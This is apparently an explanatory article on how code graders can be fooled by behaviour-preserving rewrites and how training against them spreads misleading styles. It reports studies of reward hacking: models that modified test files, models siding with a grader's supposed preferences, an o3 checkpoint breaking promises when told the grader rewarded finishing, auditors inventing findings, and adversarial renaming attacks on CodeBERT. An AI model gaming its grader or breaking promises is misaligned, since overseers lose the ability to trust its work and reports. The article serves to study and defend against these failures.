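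A more decisive experiment would train copies of one grader on one, two, four and eight rewrite families, with the original programs and mutants with confirmed bugs in every training set. It would then test each copy on families absent from its training. If the loss on unseen families kept shrinking towards zero as the number of training families grew, that would be good evidence that the grader was learning to track program behaviour. If it levelled off while the loss on familiar families disappeared, the grader would probably be learning individual edits.

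The researchers should then run a new search against each trained copy and report its success after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. To test the case for reasoning, they could ask the grader to predict each program's output on specific inputs, before and after rewriting. If the grader gave correct verdicts but predicted the wrong outputs, that would suggest it wasn't relying on an accurate trace.

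## Do running the code, normalising it or voting solve the problem?

Each solves part of the problem. Grading a program by running it makes the grade almost immune to rewrites, but tests still accept many incorrect programs. Normalising, or putting every program into one standard form before grading, completely removes the effect of renaming and comments but does not undo most other rewrites. Voting over random rewrites makes a rewrite chosen to fool the grader less likely to succeed and can provide a mathematical guarantee, though so far only a narrow one. All three work without retraining the grader, so they don't depend on which rewrites its training data included.

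### Why don't rewrites affect a test suite?

A test suite checks only a program's outputs, so a rewrite that preserves behaviour does not change the test results. This holds however many edits the rewrite contains, and even if someone searched for edits that would mislead a grader.

There are a few exceptions besides the time limits mentioned earlier. The tests for the running example call `largest([3, 8, 5])`, so renaming that function makes them all fail. Programs that use random numbers, or whose parts run at the same time, can pass once and fail the next time without being rewritten. Repeated runs help detect this.

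The software that runs the tests and checks their results also has to be sound. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in repairing the interpreter for the PHP programming language, in which the repaired interpreter was used in judging its own test results.

### What do tests miss?

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reproduce 212 small changes from the history of eight C projects. They ran the projects' own test suites where they could, and two PhD students then inspected every patch. GPT-4o's patches passed 124 of 143 test-suite runs, but the students judged only 69 of its 212 patches correct. Nine of those 69 were for a project without a test suite, so at most 60 of the 124 passing patches were correct. On FFmpeg, a large video-processing project,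 all 56 tested patches passed, but only 10 of the project's 75 patches were correct.

The main reason is that many of the original fixes came without a new test. If the old suite never detected the bug, it will pass a patch that leaves the bug in place, even an empty patch. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged for 15 of the 212 tasks. Current models probably write far fewer wrong patches, since GPT-4o is now old and had only one attempt at each task, but the gaps in the projects' test suites would remain.

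Security repairs have a similar problem. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that many benchmarks only check whether a known input still crashes the program. It is based on *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026), which collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects, along with the tests each project's developers added when they fixed the bug. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. Of the patches that stopped the crash, 32.7% failed the developers' tests.

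One of the bugs was in PHP's `range` function, which crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])`. The developers corrected the check that decides how to handle inputs of mixed types. A more defensive patch adds a check where the crash occurred and raises an error if either input isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests, but the defensive one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. Only the developers' new test distinguishes the two patches.

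The older suites were little help in general, since Opus 4.7 passed them 94.6% of the time and the much weaker Claude Sonnet 4.0 passed them 97.3% of the time. However, the developers' tests reflect one project's design choices, so some of the patches that failed them may have been reasonable alternatives.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check that depends less on hand-written tests. It used fuzzing to generate many more inputs for each of 213 security bugs. A patch had to stop the crash on every related input, give the same results as a reference fix on harmless inputs, and pass the project's unit tests. The three best agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks but solved only 57–59% under the full check. Across 11 agents, checking only the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. That ratio may be lower for ordinary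 security bugs, because the researchers chose bugs whose real cause lay outside the functions in the crash report, which makes it easy to stop the crash without fixing the cause.

### Can better tests close the gap?

These methods can reduce the problem. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified in two stages. A language model first wrote tests for relevant lines that the old tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and new tests to reject them. This applies the mutation idea from earlier sections to the test suite.

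The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the originals, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. An earlier study of three systems, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), estimated that 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. The estimate depends on how thoroughly researchers check the patches and on which systems wrote them.

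One task asked for a change in how Django, the web framework, passes a password to a database program. The reference patch converts the password to a string first. The original tests used only string passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed them but failed a new test with a non-string password. Whether those patches are wrong depends on whether the task required support for such passwords, which a test alone can't show.

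Stronger tests can also reject more correct code. Wu, Feng and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed textually from the developers' own. A test that requires the developers' wording of an error message, for example, could reject such a patch. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model loosen tests that were too specific. They also looked for equivalent patches that failed the tests, but relied on a majority vote of three language models to decide which patches were equivalent.

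Language models also write incorrect tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a known correct patch failed 65 of the 105 model-written tests that gave a clear result. If a trusted solution is available, running each new test on it first catches this kind of mistake.

A correct patch can also fail for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. In one case that Le, Shi and Xing describe, an agent fixed a bug and sensibly updated the project's test file. The evaluation software then couldn't insert the developers' tests into the changed file, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected about 32% of cases in one complete run. The researchers now restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests.

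### Putting programs into a standard form

When a grader works from text, another option is to remove the differences before it sees the program. A simple normaliser could parse the code, discard comments and layout, and rename everything the programmer named in order of appearance. The buggy `largest` function then becomes:

```python
def f(v1):
    v2 = 0
    for v3 in v1:
        if v3 > v2:
            v2 = v3
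    return v2
```

The version with `kqz` and the version with the false comment produce exactly the same text. If N is the normaliser, T a rewrite that it removes and f the grader, then

N(T(x)) = N(x), and so f(N(T(x))) = f(N(x))

This holds for every possible renaming, including the one a search would find. If the grader's answers vary between runs, its verdicts can still differ, but its chance of accepting the program is the same for every version.

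The repaired function has `v2 = v1[0]` on its second line, so a grader can still tell it from the buggy one. Each variable also keeps a distinct name, so `return v2` and `return v3` remain different.

Many rewrites survive, though:

| Rewrite of `largest` | Same text after normalising? |
|---|---|
| New variable names | Yes |
| False comment | Yes |
| Minified layout | Yes |
| False claim in a docstring | Only if the rule also removes docstrings |
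| `n > best` written as `best < n` | No |
| For-loop converted to a while-loop | No |
| Unused variable added | No |
| Whole body replaced by `return max([0] + numbers)` | No |

Normalising can even enlarge the difference between two versions of the code. If somebody adds an unused variable at the top of the function, it takes the name `v2`, so the running maximum becomes `v3` and the loop variable becomes `v4`, which changes most of the lines below.

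Further rules could delete unused variables or write every comparison in the same direction, when the preconditions described earlier hold. But no list of rules can convert all equivalent programs to the same form, because comparing those forms would then show whether any two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do.

### What does normalising cost?

A readability grader needs the original names, comments and layout, so it should receive the original program. The choice is less clear for a correctness grader, because names and comments often help a model follow the code. A comment may also state a fact that the code doesn't, such as that a list is already sorted.

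The available evidence is indirect. In *R2E-Gym*, a verifier for coding agents chose among 26 candidates, and the success rate fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it saw only the final patch instead of the full record of the agent's work. Showing only the patch removes far more than comments and names, including potentially useful output from commands the agent ran. The smoothing study described below found a much smaller drop from scrambling names, a little over one percentage point. But its model was only about 64% accurate to begin with and may have made little use of the names.

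Normalisation rules can also remove too much. To detect patches that agents might have memorised, *PatchBench* compared them with the developers' patches after removing comments and replacing literal values, such as numbers and error messages, with placeholders. This is suitable for detecting copies, since a copied patch with a new error message is still a copy. Replacing literal values would be a serious mistake in a correctness grader, because a loop that starts at 0 would look identical to one that starts at 1.

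### Voting over random rewrites

A grader can also judge many random rewrites of a program and take the majority verdict. If it instead answers the same question several times, any misleading text is present every time. Using new names for each vote breaks up a combination of names that someone chose because it misled the grader.

In an example from *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026), CodeBERT correctly classified a short C function as defective, but classified it as sound after an attack changed the parameter names `nbits` and `inverse` to `mp3` and `CPUArchState`. Most other names would not have had this effect, so a majority vote over randomly renamed copies of the function is likely to be right.

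Voting helps only if the random rewrites change the misleading part of the code. If they change names but not comments, the false comment on `largest` appears in every copy and may sway every vote.

### How does randomised smoothing give a guarantee?

Randomised smoothing is a form of voting that comes with a proof of robustness. Researchers developed it for images and text, and Han and colleagues adapted it to code. Their method makes 100 altered copies of a program, gives each to the model and takes the most common answer. To make each copy, it picks 90% of the program's identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them, changing each name the same way wherever it occurs.

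The proof is easiest to follow if the copies hide the selected names completely. Suppose that a program has h identifiers, each copy keeps k of them, and an adversary has renamed r. The chance that a copy keeps at least one of the adversary's names is

β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In all other copies the adversary's names are hidden, so nothing distinguishes them from copies of the original program. The renaming can therefore affect at most a share β of the votes. If the model gives the right answer on a share p of copies of the original, its share on copies of the renamed program is at least p − β. The majority verdict cannot change while p − β is above one half.

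If a program has ten identifiers, each copy keeps one, and all 100 copies get the right answer, a standard statistical bound gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 93%. When the adversary renames two identifiers, β is 20%, so at least 73% of votes are right. With four renamed, at least 53% are right, but with five the bound falls to 43%, which is less than a majority. The guarantee, called the certified radius, therefore covers up to four renamed identifiers.

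Han and colleagues tested the method on CodeBERT with three attacks that search for misleading rewrites. The average attack success rate fell from 42.4% to 9.7% for defect detection and from 21.5% to 1.3% for clone detection. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 61.86% to 62.15% for defect detection, although the paper's abstract reports the change as a drop. Using 1,000 copies instead of 100 brought no clear benefit.

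The guarantee is much weaker than those results. For defects, it covered the renaming of 1.63 identifiers on average, in programs with an average of 6.55, so it usually doesn't cover an adversary who renames every variable. One of the three attacks also changes the structure of the code. Smoothing cut that attack's success rate from 44.4% to 11.7%, but the proof doesn't cover structural changes. It is also unclear from the paper whether the attacks searched for weaknesses in the smoothed model or only in the original one, which would be an easier test to pass.

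The method differs from its proof in two ways. First, the proof treats the selected names as hidden, but the method only edits their characters. A copy may turn `kqz` into `kqzQ`, which still differs from anything it would make out of `best`, so the original name isn't fully hidden. Second, the method subtracts β multiplied by an upper estimate of p, instead of β itself. That is valid if the model's chance of being right doesn't depend on which names survive, but the proof doesn't establish this. The two amounts are close when nearly all the votes agree. Replacing each selected name with a neutral one and subtracting β itself would fix both problems, but would reduce accuracy or the radius somewhat.

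Even a sound guarantee would show only that the verdict is stable, not that it is correct. A smoothed model with 62% accuracy on defects is wrong about 38% of programs, and voting can make those wrong verdicts more stable too. Two larger models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, were only 49% and 46% accurate after smoothing.

Voting also takes a lot of compute, because each verdict requires 100 calls to the model. This took 0.7 seconds per program with CodeBERT, but a judge that writes pages of reasoning would need far more compute. Normalising looks better for renaming, because one call covers every possible set of names. Voting is more useful for rewrites with no obvious standard form, such as different ways to structure a loop.

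### Combining tests with a model

A program's wording doesn't affect its test results, but tests often can't distinguish between two candidates. A verifier can give every candidate a different score, though the wording may influence those scores. *R2E-Gym* combines the two in a *hybrid verifier*. For each issue in SWE-bench Verified, an agent produced 26 candidate patches, and at least one was correct for 64.4% of the issues. Choosing among the patches by tests alone solved 43.7% of the issues, compared with 42.8% by the verifier alone and 51.0% by the combination.

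The experiment also shows why each method stops improving. A second agent wrote new tests for each issue, but for most issues fewer than 20% of them distinguished the best-ranked correct patch from the best-ranked incorrect one. For a small group of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones. In one case where the verifier accepted a wrong patch, the passages it attended to most were the agent's own statements that the fix worked.

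The hybrid first keeps the n patches with the highest verifier scores and drops any that do worse than the others on the project's existing tests. It then ranks the rest by

score = number of new tests passed + verifier's score

The verifier's score lies between 0 and 1, so it works as a tie-breaker in this sum. Suppose three patches pass 7, 7 and 6 tests and have verifier scores of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The second patch wins, with a total of 7.8 against 7.4 and 6.9. A flattering comment on the third patch could raise its total to 7.0 at most, which isn't enough to win. But a comment on the first could raise its verifier score above 0.8 and break the tie in its favour. A rewrite could also affect which patches get through the first round of selection.

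Shum and colleagues ordered training rewards in a similar way. An attempt that solved the issue received 1 plus the reward model's score, and other finished attempts received the score alone. The resulting model solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone.

Some projects have tests but no working environment to run them in. *SWE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the test report instead. Using it to choose among eight candidates raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%, while *R2E-Gym*'s verifier reached 59.4% on the same candidates. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) reports 80–87% accuracy for models that were given the tests and judged a patch in a single call, on a set where guessing would score 50%. Both methods work from the program's text, so they lack the protection against rewrites that running the code provides.

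### When do both graders fail?

A stricter way to combine tests with a model grader is to accept a program only if it passes both. A rewrite can then get an incorrect program accepted only if that program already passes the tests.

Requiring a program to pass both the tests and the model helps more when the two graders make different mistakes. If the tests accept 20% of incorrect programs, the model accepts 30%, and their mistakes are independent, 6% of incorrect programs pass both. If the model accepts every incorrect program that the tests accept, 20% pass both, and the model adds only its own false rejections of correct programs.

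There are good reasons to expect tests and model graders to miss some of the same bugs. The unusual case that breaks `largest` is easy for both a test writer and a model to miss. A verifier trained on test results may also miss the bugs those tests missed, because its training data counted any wrong program that passed as correct. Wu, Feng and colleagues point out that a model that writes both the patch and the tests may misread the task in the same way both times.

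The second check is therefore most useful when it comes from a different source, such as the project's developers, another model or a fuzzer. A fuzzer that compared `largest` with a trusted solution on random lists of positive and negative numbers would probably soon try an all-negative list such as [-4, -2], without anyone thinking of it.

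## What happens when an AI system is trained or selected against a fragile grader?

The system's scores can rise without its code getting better. A model that writes many versions of a program and keeps or learns from the highest-scoring ones is in effect searching for misleading rewrites, even if nobody intends it to.

### Selection favours the grader's mistakes

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 200 of them correct, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones. It accepts 180 correct programs and 80 incorrect ones, so 69% of the accepted programs are correct. If the model's style makes the grader more lenient and the false acceptance rate rises to 20%, the grader accepts 160 incorrect programs along with the same 180 correct ones, and the share that are correct falls to 53%. A rise of 10 percentage points is realistic, since the "correct code" label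 in Moon and colleagues' experiment raised the false acceptance rate by more than that on average.

If p is the share of candidates that are correct, and the grader accepts a share a of correct programs and b of incorrect ones, then

share of accepted programs that are correct = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The loss is greater on hard tasks, where p is small. The same rise in false acceptance lowers the share of accepted candidates that are correct from 90% to 82% when half of all candidates are correct, and from 32% to 19% when only 5% are.

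Best-of-N can do worse, because it picks the single highest score. Suppose 20% of candidates are correct and score 0.90, and 78% are wrong and score 0.30. The other 2% are also wrong, but their wording earns them 0.95. The final answer is correct only if the N candidates include a correct program and none of the misleading ones, which has probability 0.98ᴺ − 0.78ᴺ:

| Candidates (N) | Chance that the final answer is correct |
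|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 11 | 74% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |

With 100 candidates, choosing by score is worse than submitting the first program the model wrote. Real scores overlap more than the ones in this example, so the decline would usually be gentler. But a kind of mistake that affects only one program in 50 can still determine most outcomes if the search is long enough.

### How does training spread a style?

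Training also changes what the model writes next. GRPO, described earlier, compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If a problem is too hard for the model and all 16 attempts are wrong, a sound test suite gives every attempt zero, so the group provides no training signal. If a judge instead accepts one attempt because of a confident comment, that attempt gets 1 and the others get zero. Its advantage is then +3.87, against −0.26 for each of the others.

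Training makes everything about the accepted attempt more likely, including its bug and its comment. The next problem will probably involve a different bug, but the same kind of comment can appear again, so over thousands of problems training reinforces that kind of comment far more consistently than any particular bug.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly this happens under GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a share π of attempts and those attempts have an average advantage Ā, each batch of training adds

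Δθ = κη · π · Ā

to the behaviour's log-weight, a measure of how strongly the model favours it. The product κη is a constant of the training recipe. With equal advantages, a habit present in 10% of attempts gains ten times as much per batch as one present in 1%. Beam's developers found that frequency and advantage together predicted changes in behaviour better than the starting frequency did. They studied behaviours relevant to alignment, not coding style, though the formula makes no distinction between the two.

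If this holds for style, comments and docstrings are the most likely to become more common, because models already write many of them. Random 24-letter variable names also made judges more lenient, but a model that never produces such names can't earn a reward for them.

A style can also spread when the grader doesn't favour it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from population genetics. For a trait that is fixed for each output, it reduces to

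change in the trait's average level = Cov(w, s)

Here s is 1 if an output has the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. The covariance is positive whenever w is higher on average for outputs with the trait, whatever the reason. The researchers trained a simple model that chose from a fixed set of actions. The reward depended on each action's hidden quality, and the trait was only correlated with that quality. Traits positively correlated with quality became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

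If a model's correct programs happen to have more docstrings than its incorrect ones, docstrings will become more common even under a perfect test suite. Their spread therefore doesn't prove that the grader rewards them. Removing the docstrings from a sample of programs and grading it again would help show whether it does. If the scores stay the same, the docstrings probably spread only because they were correlated with correctness.

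### Away from familiar code

Suppose one in 100 of the programs used to train a verifier had a comment claiming correctness. If a model trained against that verifier learns to add the comment to nearly every program, the comment no longer gives one attempt an advantage over another. But the verifier is now grading programs of a kind that was rare in its training data, and its higher false acceptance rate on them applies to almost everything the model writes.

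In the earlier example, the share of all programs that the grader accepts would rise from 26% to 34%, while the share that are correct stayed at 20%. Anyone watching only the reward would see a gain of 8 points. Another style could then start to spread in the same way.

How far the model moves depends partly on how the developers calculate the reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of how traits pass to a model through a judge's scores, compared two calculations on a task unrelated to code. Summing the reward over all the tokens pushed the model towards short, typical answers, with a mean length of 29.5 characters. Averaging the reward over the tokens kept answers near their original length, at 79.2 characters. Summing also moved the model about six times as far from its starting point as averaging did, measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that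 two models give to the same outputs.

### Scores that rose without correctness

*Countdown-Code* (2026) measures the gap between score and correctness with two rewards, one used for training and a true one that records whether the model solved the task. The researchers then gave the trained models unfamiliar LeetCode problems. Among programs that passed the visible tests, 14% of those by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, as did 10% of those by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen3-8B.

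*MONA* (2025) describes an agent that first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. Its main reward for the code was the fraction of its own tests that passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, this reward also reinforced the earlier step of writing the tests, so the agent learned to write tests that were easy to pass. The reward also subtracted 0.002 for every character of code, so choosing shorter variable names to save 50 characters would raise it by 0.1, as much as passing another tenth of the tests. The penalty was meant to discourage overlong code, but it shows how a reward can favor a rewrite that doesn't change what the code does.

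Even sound tests can reward incorrect code when they give partial credit. If the buggy `largest` passes eight of ten tests, a reward equal to the pass rate gives it 0.8. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that such rewards gave models more to learn from than all-or-nothing rewards, but did not reliably produce better final results. Passing more tests was a poor measure of progress towards a fully correct program, and partly correct attempts could push the model in conflicting directions.

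These experiments show that code can earn a high reward without serving the reward's purpose, but the graders ran the programs, so a harmless rewrite could not have changed the test results. Shum and colleagues trained a coding agent on verifiers' scores, but they didn't test whether coding style contributed to the collapse described earlier.

An experiment outside code is a closer parallel to the false comment on `largest`. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded it with a score for each investigation by itself, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that rephrasing only a paper's abstract often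 raised the scores AI reviewers gave the paper.

A bad grader can also make a model's code worse without any further training. *COBALT* (2026) reports that even recent models often changed correct programs to satisfy feedback from incorrect test cases. Adding such cases to the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

### Do models learn to side with the grader?

In the cases described so far, a style could spread without the model representing the grader. A model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards and supply it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. Its test is especially relevant here because two of the three coding choices it studied normally preserve a program's behaviour. One is whether to use single or double quotation marks, and the other is whether to use for-loops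 or list comprehensions (one-line expressions that build a list). The third choice, whether to catch errors or let the program stop, can change the program's behaviour.

The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

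Δ = logit R(grader: comprehensions, users: loops) − logit R(grader: loops, users: comprehensions)

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive Δ means the model sided with the grader. Setting the two preferences against each other turned out to be essential. In early trials the documents described only one party's taste, and models inferred that everyone else shared it.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether its preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed much less over training when the conflict was between two of those other parties. The shift toward the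 grader was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

Models that had learned to cheat on tests were even more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned during training to modify the test files. Changing which style the grader supposedly preferred shifted that model's use of comprehensions by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

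Højmark and colleagues also replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The latest o3 checkpoint broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. The earliest checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time.

So a model may choose between equivalent programs according to what it believes about the grader, and this tendency can grow during training. This matters for robustness tests because the style of such a model's code is not independent of the grader's preferences. But the preferences in the study were fictional, and the experiment didn't reward any model for its choice of quotation marks. It also didn't measure whether the preferred style made a real grader accept more bugs. Switching to double quotes to suit a grader doesn't make code less correct. The risk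 arises if the grader does favour something like confident comments and the model has learned this.

The evidence that training caused the change comes from a single run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may not have encouraged the habit. Alternatively, Olmo may not have absorbed the content of the invented documents, which Højmark and colleagues say could explain any negative result on a new model.

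### Why might pleasing the grader spread?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Physics of RL* proposes that one such pressure, variety in the training problems, makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and explores this hypothesis in a toy model.

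Learning to merge two sorted lists helps a model on a few coding problems, but learning what the judge rewards helps on every problem the judge scores. If developers add new kinds of problem without training for longer, the model practises each specific skill less, while catering to the judge continues to earn rewards. In the toy model, greater variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare, but the toy model doesn't show how much variety this would take in practice.

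A flattering comment also works across problems and requires no reasoning about graders. Apollo Research's framework could help measure how strongly training promotes such comments once the reward favours them. Someone still has to test separately whether the grader favours them, by rewriting programs and grading them again.

If this reasoning is right, adding more kinds of problem won't remove the pressure towards a style as long as the same judge scores them all. Using different graders should help more. If tests alone score half of the problems, the comment won't raise scores on that half, which would roughly halve its average advantage.

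### Auditing with tests the model never trains on

Auditing should come before the other remedies because they depend on its results. At each checkpoint, developers can run a random sample of accepted programs on tests not used in the reward and compare the trend in the results with the grader's scores. With 200 programs, the margin of error is about 6 or 7 points, small enough to detect a fall from 69% correct to 53%. With 50 programs, it is about 13 points, and the same fall could easily be mistaken for chance.

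Developers can also grade the sample again after removing its comments and standardising its names. If a new checkpoint then no longer scores higher than the old one, much of its improvement was probably in style.

An audit misses whatever its tests don't cover, and repeated use makes it less reliable. If developers train 50 versions and release the one with the best audit result, they are running Best-of-50 against the audit. A second set of tests, used only once at the end, gives a fairer estimate.

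### Refreshing the grader

A grader that has fallen behind can be retrained on the model's new programs, with labels from running them. Labels from the grader's own verdicts would teach it the same mistakes again. Retraining defeated Bukharin and colleagues' attack on general reward models, which is encouraging, but that attack followed one particular method.

The new data also needs correct programs in the model's current style. Otherwise the grader could learn that confident comments indicate a bug and start rejecting good code. Rosu and Wang faced a similar problem and found they had to mix in targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms low. Their best version used these targets for half of its training.

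They also found that having a judge compare two investigations of the same target was more robust than scoring each one separately. With code, however, a style found in only one of the two programs can still decide the result. The model also keeps changing after each refresh, so the grader is always learning from slightly old programs.

### Limiting optimisation

Developers can instead limit how far the model moves. A common method maximises

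average reward − β · KL(trained model, starting model)

In the ideal solution, training multiplies each output's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a comment appears in 1% of programs and adds 0.1 to the reward without affecting anything else. With β = 0.1, the comment's odds rise by a factor of 2.7, and it ends up in just under 3% of programs. With β = 0.02, the factor is 148, and the comment ends up in 60% of programs.

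A tighter limit also holds back real improvement, though not to the same extent as changes in style. If correctness adds a full point to the reward, the odds of correct code still rise by a factor of about 22,000 with β = 0.1. The penalty therefore works well when the grader rewards style much less than correctness. It helps less on problems the model almost never solves, because changing the style may be the only way to raise the score there.

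For Best-of-N, the limit is the number of candidates, N. In the earlier example the ideal N was 11, but finding it would require an audit, because the grader's winning score keeps rising as N grows.

Other methods limit what the reward can influence. *MONA* trains the agent to write tests without rewarding that step for the later success of its code, and the agent trained this way did not learn the exploit. *R2E-Gym* uses a hybrid verifier that puts test results ahead of the verifier's score, so style matters mostly when test results are tied. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on general text, training a reward model to score paraphrases alike also improved the answers it selected.

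Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that if a model is penalised whenever a monitor detects a suspicious style, it may learn forms of the style that the monitor misses. This makes penalising the style a less reliable approach.
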